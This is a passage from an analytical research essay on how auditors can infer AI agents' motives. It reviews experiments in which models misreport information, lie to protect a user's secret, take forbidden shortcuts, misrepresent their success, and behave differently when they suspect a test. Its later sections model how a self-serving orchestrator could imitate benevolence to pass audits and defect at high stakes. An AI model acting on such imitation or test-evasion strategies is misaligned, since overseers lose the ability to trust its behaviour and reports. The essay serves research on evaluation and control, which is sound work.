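The researchers also measured an exchange rate $\beta$, the number of credits for itself that the model values as much as one credit for the other. They offered it a choice between $40\beta$ credits for itself and 40 for the other, and adjusted $\beta$ until it chose each option half the time. As in the guessing game described earlier, the switching point shows how the model weighs the other's payoff against its own. A rate of 1 means it weighs them equally.

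The prompts described the other instance in seven ways, including as the model's own "continuation", an unrelated model with similar goals, and a model from an unknown family that had mostly spent its extra resources on video games. In the private setting, the other instance would not learn what the model had decided. In the public setting, future partners would see all the model's choices. In the "repeated evaluation" setting, the prompt said that this was a simulated evaluation used in training, and that the reward was the number of credits a model accumulated, averaged over many runs.

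| Model | Private | Public | Repeated evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | Values credits for its continuation, a "fork" of itself or a model with similar goals as much as its own, and others' credits less | Gives others more credits and better tasks | Gives up much less for others |
| GLM 5.3 | Shows some concern for every partner's survival | Gives more to models unlike itself | Cooperates less with everyone |
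| Claude Fable 5.1 | Values nearly every partner's credits as much as its own | Hardly changes | Favours credits for copies of itself |

GPT Sol 5.6 treated a "continuation" and a "fork" differently, although the prompt described both as instances with the same weights and context. It often let itself be shut down so that a continuation could earn 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. The two should be equally useful to it, so Perrault and Wilder infer that it cares more about the continuation. This is evidence of concern for others only if the model regards the continuation as somebody else, because a model that regards it as its own future may just be looking after itself.

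With less familiar partners, GPT Sol 5.6 was more generous when future partners would see its choices. Publicity doesn't change who the current partner is, so Perrault and Wilder attribute the difference to reputation. But publicity did not make the model more willing to shut down for a partner, or less willing to let a partner shut down. Similarly, GLM 5.3 protected partners from shutdown at about the same rate in private and in public, but gave distant models more credits and better tasks when others would find out.

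Claude Fable 5.1 usually let itself shut down so that a partner could earn the 10,000 credits, and refused to let a partner shut down for 100. The main exception was that it was more willing, in all three settings, to let the partner that played video games shut down. Since publicity made little difference, Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was mostly not instrumental.

The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. Fable already gave up its preferred tasks nearly every time in private, so publicity could hardly have made it more generous. The exchange rate is a better test because it could have risen above 1. When Perrault and Wilder asked Fable in public whether it would shut down for its own continuation, it refused to answer 43 of 48 times, leaving only five answers.

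Perrault and Wilder added the repeated evaluation to see whether models would cooperate with copies of themselves, whose behaviour they could predict. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 mostly kept more credits instead. Fable valued credits for copies more and became more willing to let copies shut down if that earned more, as if it were maximising the total for models like itself. However, the prompt tells the model what its reward is, so it may have changed the model's objective as well as its circumstances.

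The results may not carry over to other tasks. Perrault and Wilder say that different wording can dramatically change how current models behave, and that nobody knows whether credits work as incentives for a model or the model is playing a role. They offer the experiment mainly as a method for studying future models with more settled dispositions.

### Comparing choices with stated reasons

If models explained their motives reliably, researchers could read the explanations and would not need to vary the incentives. Perrault and Wilder checked this by having GPT Sol 5.6 label whether each response mentioned the motive they were testing, such as reputation in the public setting. On 50 responses that they inspected by hand, they agreed with its labels 90% of the time. They then divided the change in behaviour, $\Delta$, between responses that mentioned the motive and responses that did not:

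$$\Delta=\sum_k \mathbb E\bigl[\mathbf 1_k\,(Y-m_0)\bigr].$$

Here $k$ is the label, $Y$ is 1 if the model cooperates and 0 otherwise, and $m_0$ is the cooperation rate in the comparison setting.

Suppose a model cooperates 40% of the time in private. In public, half of its responses mention reputation, and 75% of those cooperate, compared with 45% of the rest. Cooperation is then 20 percentage points higher in public. Responses that mention reputation contribute $0.5\times(0.75-0.40)$, or 17.5 points of that increase, so the stated reasons account for most of it.

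For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning is visible, most of the change in behaviour usually came from responses that stated the motive. But GLM also divided up tasks differently with the partner that played video games, and did not clearly explain why in its reasoning. For GPT Sol 5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning. GPT Sol 5.6's summaries understated several changes in its behaviour or left them out almost entirely. Fable's summaries were more informative but also missed some changes.

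Perrault and Wilder also counted how often each model referred to the situation as a test or simulation, in 400 responses per model.

| Model | Private | Public | Repeated evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

GPT Sol 5.6 mentioned a test in only 4 of its 400 responses, although in about a third of them the prompt had said that it was an evaluation. A model can therefore know about a test without mentioning it, so these percentages are minimum estimates of how often models recognise one. They don't show whether a model that recognises a test changes its behaviour to suit the observer.

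### From cooperation to withholding

Perrault and Wilder study cooperation, where it is clear who gains when one agent gives another credits. Withholding a report, however, may help or harm the agents who would have received it, so a researcher studying withholding has to vary the effect on those agents as well as the controller's stake.

Suppose an orchestrator in the credit environment has a report that would save its team 40 credits, but it earns $x$ credits for withholding the report. The researcher raises $x$ until the orchestrator withholds half the time. If this happens at $x = 40$, the exchange rate is 1 and the welfare weight is 0.5. In a second set of jobs, the report would cost the team 40 credits because the agents would build clashing substitutes, but the orchestrator earns $x$ credits for forwarding it.

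A benevolent orchestrator forwards the report in the first set of jobs and withholds it in the second, whatever it would earn by doing otherwise. A self-serving one does the reverse. An orchestrator that withholds the report in both sets may have a habit of saying little, which a researcher who ran only the first set might mistake for greed.

The four strategies for studying cooperation can then help explain why the orchestrator helps the team when it does:

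- The researcher can tell the orchestrator that later teams will see which reports it withheld. If it then forwards more of the useful ones, it cares about its reputation.
- The report can affect how enjoyable the team's tasks are instead of how many credits it earns. An orchestrator that still gives up something to forward the report is less likely to be hoping for repayment.
- The team can consist of "continuations" or "forks" that are equally useful to the orchestrator. If it informs one group more fully than the other, usefulness does not explain the difference.
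- The team can have goals similar to the orchestrator's or different from them. If this makes no difference, the orchestrator is probably not informing the team just to advance its own goals.

A gift of credits has the same effect whatever the recipient believes, but a report has an effect only if the team acts on it. The researcher should therefore also ask the orchestrator how it expects the team to respond, to check whether that expectation is wrong.

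Researchers could check the method on orchestrators whose motives they already know. A test of withholding would have to recover known welfare weights before anyone relied on it to estimate unknown ones. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tried something similar with collusion. They used prompts to give agents a secret goal alongside the official one, then compared how strongly the prompt promoted the secret goal with how strongly it showed in the agents' behaviour. The two can differ, since agents often planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't further the plan.

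### A relay that misreports

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that withhold or distort information. They call this strategic if it raises the agent's expected payoff at the expense of the system, though their formula also allows the system's payoff to stay the same. A benevolent controller does not fit the definition, because its silence makes the system better off. To apply the definition, a researcher has to know how everyone would have done if the agent had told the truth.

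In one experiment, two drones explore a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator selects several cells and gives one drone, the relay, their true values. The relay reports the values to its partner, which cannot check them. The partner picks a cell, and then the relay picks one of the others. The relay's instructions are to maximise the team's score first and its own score second. In eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the relay's 128 reports were false. Most often, it described a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

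In the run that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, these lies did not lower the team's score. Every round offered one cell worth 2 points and one worth 1. The relay described the 1 as a 2, so the partner took it and left the relay the real 2. If the relay had been honest, the partner would have taken the 2 and left the relay the 1. The team would still have scored 3 points per round, but the four-round totals, 8 points for the relay and 4 for its partner, would have been reversed.

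The relay was therefore doing what its instructions rewarded. A relay that cared only about the team's total would have been indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so its motive can't be inferred from the total. Its habit of keeping the best cells suggests it was pursuing its own score. But every run used the same incentives, and the headline figure includes all false reports, whether or not they helped the relay.

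To find out whether the relay's interest in its own score caused the false reports, researchers would have to remove that interest from its instructions and see whether the rate of false reports falls. They could also add rounds in which a lie helps the relay but lowers the team's total. In those rounds, a relay that followed its instructions would tell the truth, while one that put its own score first would continue to lie.

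### Keeping a user's secret

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) varies both what agents may reveal and whether they have anything to hide. It simulates a company in which AI agents assign work on behalf of four employees. Private messages show that two of the employees, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with their colleague Bob because of repeated harassment. One of the two has to take the task with Bob, but the agents' instructions forbid revealing what employees have said in private. When other agents ask why Alice wants the other task, her agent cannot be honest, keep her secret and be sure of getting her that task all at once.

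The main experiment used seven models whose reasoning the researchers could read. Across 70 runs, 140 agents acted for Alice or Carol, and 135 of them tried to avoid Bob. Of those, 41 made false claims, for example about Alice's qualifications for the other task, and another 66 misled the others by presenting a true consideration as if it were their real reason. Only 16 runs ended with a valid assignment.

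Taraz and colleagues then varied the confidentiality instruction. With no instruction, 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. This fell to 29% with the standard instruction and 1% with a stricter one. The share of agents that misled nobody also fell, from 38% with no instruction to 20% with the standard one and 21% with the stricter one. The instruction therefore causes much of the withholding and some of the deception. When the researchers added an order never to lie on Alice's behalf, about 30% of agents still made false claims.

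In a further experiment, Alice wants to avoid Bob, and a colleague named George asks her for some time at 4 pm, the only time Bob can meet. Alice's agent can accept George's request and then tell Bob that she is busy. GPT Sol 5.6 used this excuse in eight of ten runs, while three other models used it in at most two. Control runs removed the reason for deception by dropping Alice's wish to avoid Bob. In those runs, her agent usually suggested moving George's appointment. So the agents that used the excuse were helping Alice avoid Bob and did not think the appointment was fixed.

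The comparison also shows how much a judgement about an agent can depend on its options. In the main experiment, 11 of the 20 agents running GPT Sol 5.6 misled nobody, and often revealed the secret instead. The stricter confidentiality rule in the excuse experiment may have discouraged agents from revealing it.

The control shows which goal the excuse served, but not why the agent adopted that goal. An agent that cared about Alice's safety would hide her reason, and so would one that had learned to please its user to earn a higher score. The agents in *Trilemma* had no explicit payoff of their own, so the researchers could not vary one to test these explanations.

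To separate the two motives, a researcher could give the agent credits whenever Alice avoids Bob and, in some runs, add a message from Alice saying she now wants the team to know about the harassment, even if this means she gets the task with Bob. After that message, an agent acting for Alice's sake would disclose the harassment, while an agent that wanted the credits would still keep it secret whenever secrecy made Alice more likely to get the other task.

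## Controllers that know they are being judged

Changing the environment reveals a controller's objective only if the controller still chooses the policy that best serves that objective in the new environment. If it knows that an auditor will replace it after a bad result, it may choose a policy that will pass the audit. Lowering the external benefit to 0.5 would then not distinguish the two orchestrators in the joining example, because both would disclose everything.

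### Friends, enemies and stakes

The same problem arises with advisers. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes a receiver who relies on a better-informed sender over many rounds, some much more important than others. The sender may be a friend, who shares her interests, or an enemy, whose interests oppose hers. The sender chooses each message after seeing the state, unlike a controller in the persuasion model, which commits to a rule beforehand. The receiver acts on the message, finds out whether it was true and decides how far to trust the next one.

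An enemy gains when the receiver believes its lie, but she stops listening once she discovers it. The enemy therefore tells the truth while the stakes are low and lies when they are high enough to justify losing its reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how governments manage secret sources of intelligence, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in models of this kind.

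Good behaviour at low stakes is weak evidence that a controller is benevolent. Suppose an auditor thinks friend and enemy equally likely. A friend would always tell the truth, while an enemy would tell it 90% of the time at low stakes but 20% of the time at high stakes. Ten honest low-stakes reports raise the probability of a friend from 50% to 74%, while one honest high-stakes report raises it to 83%. If an enemy never lied at low stakes, no number of low-stakes reports would help the auditor tell the two apart.

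An auditor can learn more from bad behaviour at low stakes than from good behaviour. The AI security company Gray Swan argues that a model that cheats on low-stakes tasks will cause larger problems when more is at stake, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. In its test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Under Sobel's model, frequent cheating is a reason to worry, but a rate near zero is little reassurance, because an enemy waiting for higher stakes would also rarely cheat.

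### One test in the joining example

Suppose the auditor runs one test round with an external benefit of 0.5 and removes any orchestrator that pools. A self-serving orchestrator that pools earns $0.6f$ and loses the job. If it discloses everything, it earns $0.3f$ now and can pool in every later, untested round for $0.6f$. With a discount factor $\delta$, it imitates the benevolent orchestrator if

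$$0.3f+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,0.6f\ \ge\ 0.6f ,$$

which holds whenever $\delta$ is at least 1/3.

At $\delta=0.9$, the later rounds are worth $5.4f$ to the orchestrator. Pooling in the test round gains it only 0.6 times half the test fee, so the auditor would have to raise that fee above $18f$ before the orchestrator revealed itself. In general, the test fee has to be more than $2\delta/(1-\delta)$ times the normal fee.

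The orchestrator may imitate even if it isn't sure that it is in a test. If it assigns probability $p$ to being in one, pooling at the normal fee gains $0.3f$ but puts the later rounds at risk with probability $p$. It imitates when $p$ is at least $(1-\delta)/(2\delta)$.

| Discount factor | Test fee above which it pools, if sure of the test | Suspicion at which it imitates, at the normal fee |
|---|---|---|
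| 0.5 | 2 times the normal fee | 50% |
| 0.9 | 18 times | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 198 times | 0.5% |

An orchestrator that pools in the test round is probably not benevolent, unless it is wrong about the benefit. Disclosing in that round doesn't show that an orchestrator is benevolent, because a self-serving one that is patient may also disclose.

A good imitator also has to know what a benevolent controller would do. When the external benefit is 1.5, a benevolent controller pools. A self-serving orchestrator that assumed auditors always reward openness would disclose even then, and an auditor who knew the benefit would notice. Mixing jobs with benefits above and below 1 therefore catches imitators that misunderstand the test, but not those that know the environment as well as the auditor does.

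### Starting with small stakes

Employers and business partners often begin with small matters and increase the stakes as trust grows. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows why this can be best for both sides. In the model, a sender with known preferences gives advice each round to a receiver who either shares those preferences or is biased, and only the receiver knows which. A biased receiver who acts on her bias gets no useful advice afterwards, so she may pose as unbiased to keep the advice coming.

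If the possible bias is large and the receiver starts with a poor reputation, the stakes in the best equilibrium rise from round to round. The larger the possible bias, the lower the stakes start and the faster they grow. They rise at a rate that leaves a biased receiver indifferent between acting unbiased and acting on her bias. She sometimes acts on it, so each unbiased decision is some evidence that the receiver is unbiased.

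The sender would rather keep informing a biased receiver than stop communicating, and the receiver would rather keep getting advice, so neither wants her bias exposed in the first round. But an auditor deciding whether to trust an orchestrator with larger jobs may want to know its motive immediately.

Rising stakes can also delay exposure. Suppose the external benefit is always 0.5, the auditor inspects every round, and the self-serving orchestrator knows which round is the last and doesn't discount the future. As long as its fee never falls by more than half from one round to the next, it discloses in every round except the last. If the fee rises every round, the orchestrator therefore pools only in the round that pays it the most.

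### When endless messages don't help

In Sobel's model, the receiver learns after each round whether the message was true. If she never finds out, even an unlimited record may not reveal the sender's motive. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, study receivers who hear an endless series of messages about a fixed state, either 1 or 0. Before each message, the sender gets a private signal that is right 75% of the time. A truthful sender passes every signal on, while a malevolent one, which wants receivers to get the state wrong, reverses every signal.

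Suppose 75% of the messages are 1s. A truthful sender produces this record in state 1, and a malevolent one produces exactly the same record in state 0. If a receiver initially thinks the sender is truthful with probability $\lambda$ and the state is 1 with probability $\omega$, she ends up with

$$P(\text{truthful})=P(\text{state }1)=\frac{\lambda\omega}{\lambda\omega+(1-\lambda)(1-\omega)} .$$

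With $\omega=0.5$, this equals $\lambda$, so she learns nothing about the sender's motive. After hearing the same messages, a receiver who was 80% sure the sender was truthful becomes 80% sure that the state is 1, while one who was 80% sure the sender was malevolent becomes 80% sure that the state is 0. Cheng and Hsiaw call the malevolent sender's strategy doublespeak, because it misrepresents what the sender knows using messages that another kind of sender could have sent in the opposite state.

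An orchestrator that earns a fee per joiner is closer to their "single-minded" sender, which wants the same action in both states. It ignores its signals and sends 75% 1s whatever the state, as a truthful sender would if the state were 1. Suppose state 1 means that a company's jobs are good, which has a probability of 0.3, and agents again need a probability of at least 0.5 to join. After a favourable record, they join only if

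$$0.3\ \ge\ 0.7\,(1-\lambda),$$

so the probability that the sender is single-minded must be no more than 3/7. This is the same 3/7 as in the original pooling rule. Agents will tolerate favourable messages about bad jobs up to 3/7 of the time, whether the cause is a known rule or doubt about who is speaking.

If only a quarter of the messages are 1s, the sender must be truthful, because a single-minded sender would never send so few. An auditor can therefore learn more from a controller's unwelcome reports than from its welcome ones.

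In the same model, a welfare-maximising policymaker who fears doublespeak may restrict the sender to one message or none, because a long record would mislead receivers more convincingly. A government that wanted to quieten an honest critic could give the same reason.

A sender that wants receivers to think well of it may give up doublespeak, but that doesn't always make it informative. Cheng and Hsiaw find that, for some pairs of possible sender types, concern for reputation leaves only equilibria in which receivers learn nothing.

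### Whether AI models recognise tests

AI models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

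In the institute's tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The model's predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this distinction and criticises Anthropic for reporting mainly on recognition. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic did find signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema points out that this percentage doesn't measure whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

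Controllers can behave worse when they know they are being judged. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test, which measured whether agents heeded warnings, with the same models in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models said they suspected a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

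A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. When a model guessed the purpose correctly, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed almost the opposite, that the test measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate, but naming the right purpose raised the rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. The six models were in the position of an orchestrator that is trying to pass an audit but doesn't know whether the auditor is looking for pooling or disclosure.

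peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from a single added line. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The line also hints at the purpose of the test, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. It fits a model that behaves well only when someone is watching, but it also fits one that reads the line as a clue that shortcuts are unwelcome.

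Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in an evaluation by the institute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. The two explanations are observationally equivalent as long as the models recognise the tests. To separate them, researchers would need to observe the models in situations that the models believe are real.

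### Making imitation harder

More realistic tests are the obvious response, but they may not work for long. Infobae reports that OpenAI has found newer models notice artificial settings more easily, so a scenario that seemed real to one generation may not fool the next. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also works on making tests more realistic but doesn't rely on that alone.

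An auditor can instead wait for the environment to change on its own. The external benefit varies across ordinary jobs, and an orchestrator has less reason to suspect that one of these jobs is a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

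Such records show how agents behave outside tests. To infer a motive from them, an auditor also has to know how the agent's stake and the effect on others varied between sessions. Nobody has held the rest of the environment fixed, so the agent's fee may, for example, fall along with the benefit to others. An orchestrator that expects somebody to read every record may also imitate benevolent behavior in ordinary work.

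High-stakes tests tempt the controller more, but a very large fee may make it suspect that it is being tested. If the stakes are real, a controller that fails the test does real harm. Simulated stakes avoid that harm, but a controller that notices the simulation can't be tempted, because the fee is worthless to it.

A large enough fee can also tempt a controller that would behave well in every ordinary round. Suppose a controller puts a weight of 0.9 on welfare and 0.1 on fees, its normal fee is 1, and the external benefit is always 0.5. One more joiner in the bad state is worth $-0.45+0.1=-0.35$ to it, so it discloses even when nobody is watching. If the auditor raises the fee to 20 for one test round, the same joiner is worth $-0.45+2=1.55$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a successor that would serve welfare equally well, the controller pools and is replaced. The auditor has learnt how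 the controller responds to a fee of 20, which matters only if the controller might receive such a fee outside the test.

The auditor could also make future jobs matter less to the orchestrator. A self-serving orchestrator that believes it is on its last job has no reason to imitate a benevolent one, so it pools at the normal fee. This works only if the orchestrator believes it has no future jobs to protect, and an AI orchestrator may think the developer will use the result to decide whether to deploy other copies of the same model.

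Independent information about the state is more useful because it doesn't depend on what the controller believes about the test. It also resolves doublespeak, because a receiver who learns that the state is 1 can tell from a record with 75% 1s that the sender was truthful rather than malevolent. In the joining example, an orchestrator that discloses everything never recommends a bad job, while half of a pooling orchestrator's recommendations are bad. An auditor who checks five randomly chosen recommendations afterward would miss the pooling only about 3% of the time.

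The auditor shouldn't leave these checks to the receivers. In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, receivers can pay to learn the state after hearing the messages, but too few do so to deter doublespeak, and some pay when they don't need to. Outside reviewers can do the checks instead. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which staff from Transluce, an AI research organisation, will work at OpenAI, review its internal alignment evaluations and publish their own account of how well those evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour.

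An auditor who removes the controller's private stake does not need to discover its motive. A fee of zero would leave the self-serving orchestrator indifferent between disclosing and pooling, so the auditor should replace the fee with a small share of total welfare. The orchestrator then discloses when the benefit is 0.5 and pools when it is 1.5, because those choices maximize its share. This works only if the auditor can measure welfare and knows every stake the controller has. An auditor can cancel a fee from an outside company, but not an unidentified goal that a model picked up in training.

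### When imitation is good enough

An auditor may not mind being fooled by a self-serving controller that never stops imitating a benevolent one. When the external benefit is 0.5, agents and outsiders do equally well under full disclosure, whatever the orchestrator's reason for disclosing. Sobel likewise sees reputation as a justification for long-term relationships without binding contracts.

To sustain imitation, the auditor can inspect rounds at random. Suppose each round has a probability $q$ of an inspection that the orchestrator can't foresee, and an inspection that finds pooling costs it the job. With a discount factor of 0.9, disclosing in every round is worth $3f$ to it. Pooling in every round is worth

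$$\frac{0.6f}{1-0.9(1-q)} ,$$

which is no more than $3f$ if $q$ is at least 1/9. Inspecting one round in nine is therefore enough to make a self-serving orchestrator behave like a benevolent one indefinitely.

The arrangement fails if the orchestrator can recognise an inspection. It then discloses during inspections and pools the rest of the time, and each round of pooling lowers welfare by 0.15 per agent. The arrangement also fails near the end of the relationship, when the orchestrator has little left to lose, or if the orchestrator gains enough influence to prevent its own removal.

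Even when inspections are unpredictable, one unusually valuable job can end the imitation. The orchestrator pools on any job that pays more than $9q$ times the normal fee, or nine times if the auditor inspects every round. With a single known test, the threshold was 18 times the normal fee, because the orchestrator could expect to pool afterwards. Permanent inspection halves its expected later earnings, so it has less to lose by revealing itself.

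Noise also makes imitation less stable because, as *Dynamic Deception* (2016) explains, an informed player whom others observe only imperfectly is tempted to use up his advantage little by little. A self-serving orchestrator might slip in an occasional bad job that looks like an honest mistake. In the paper's model, the expected time until the truth comes out completely is infinite, so an auditor can't count on small deceptions to expose the orchestrator by any particular date.
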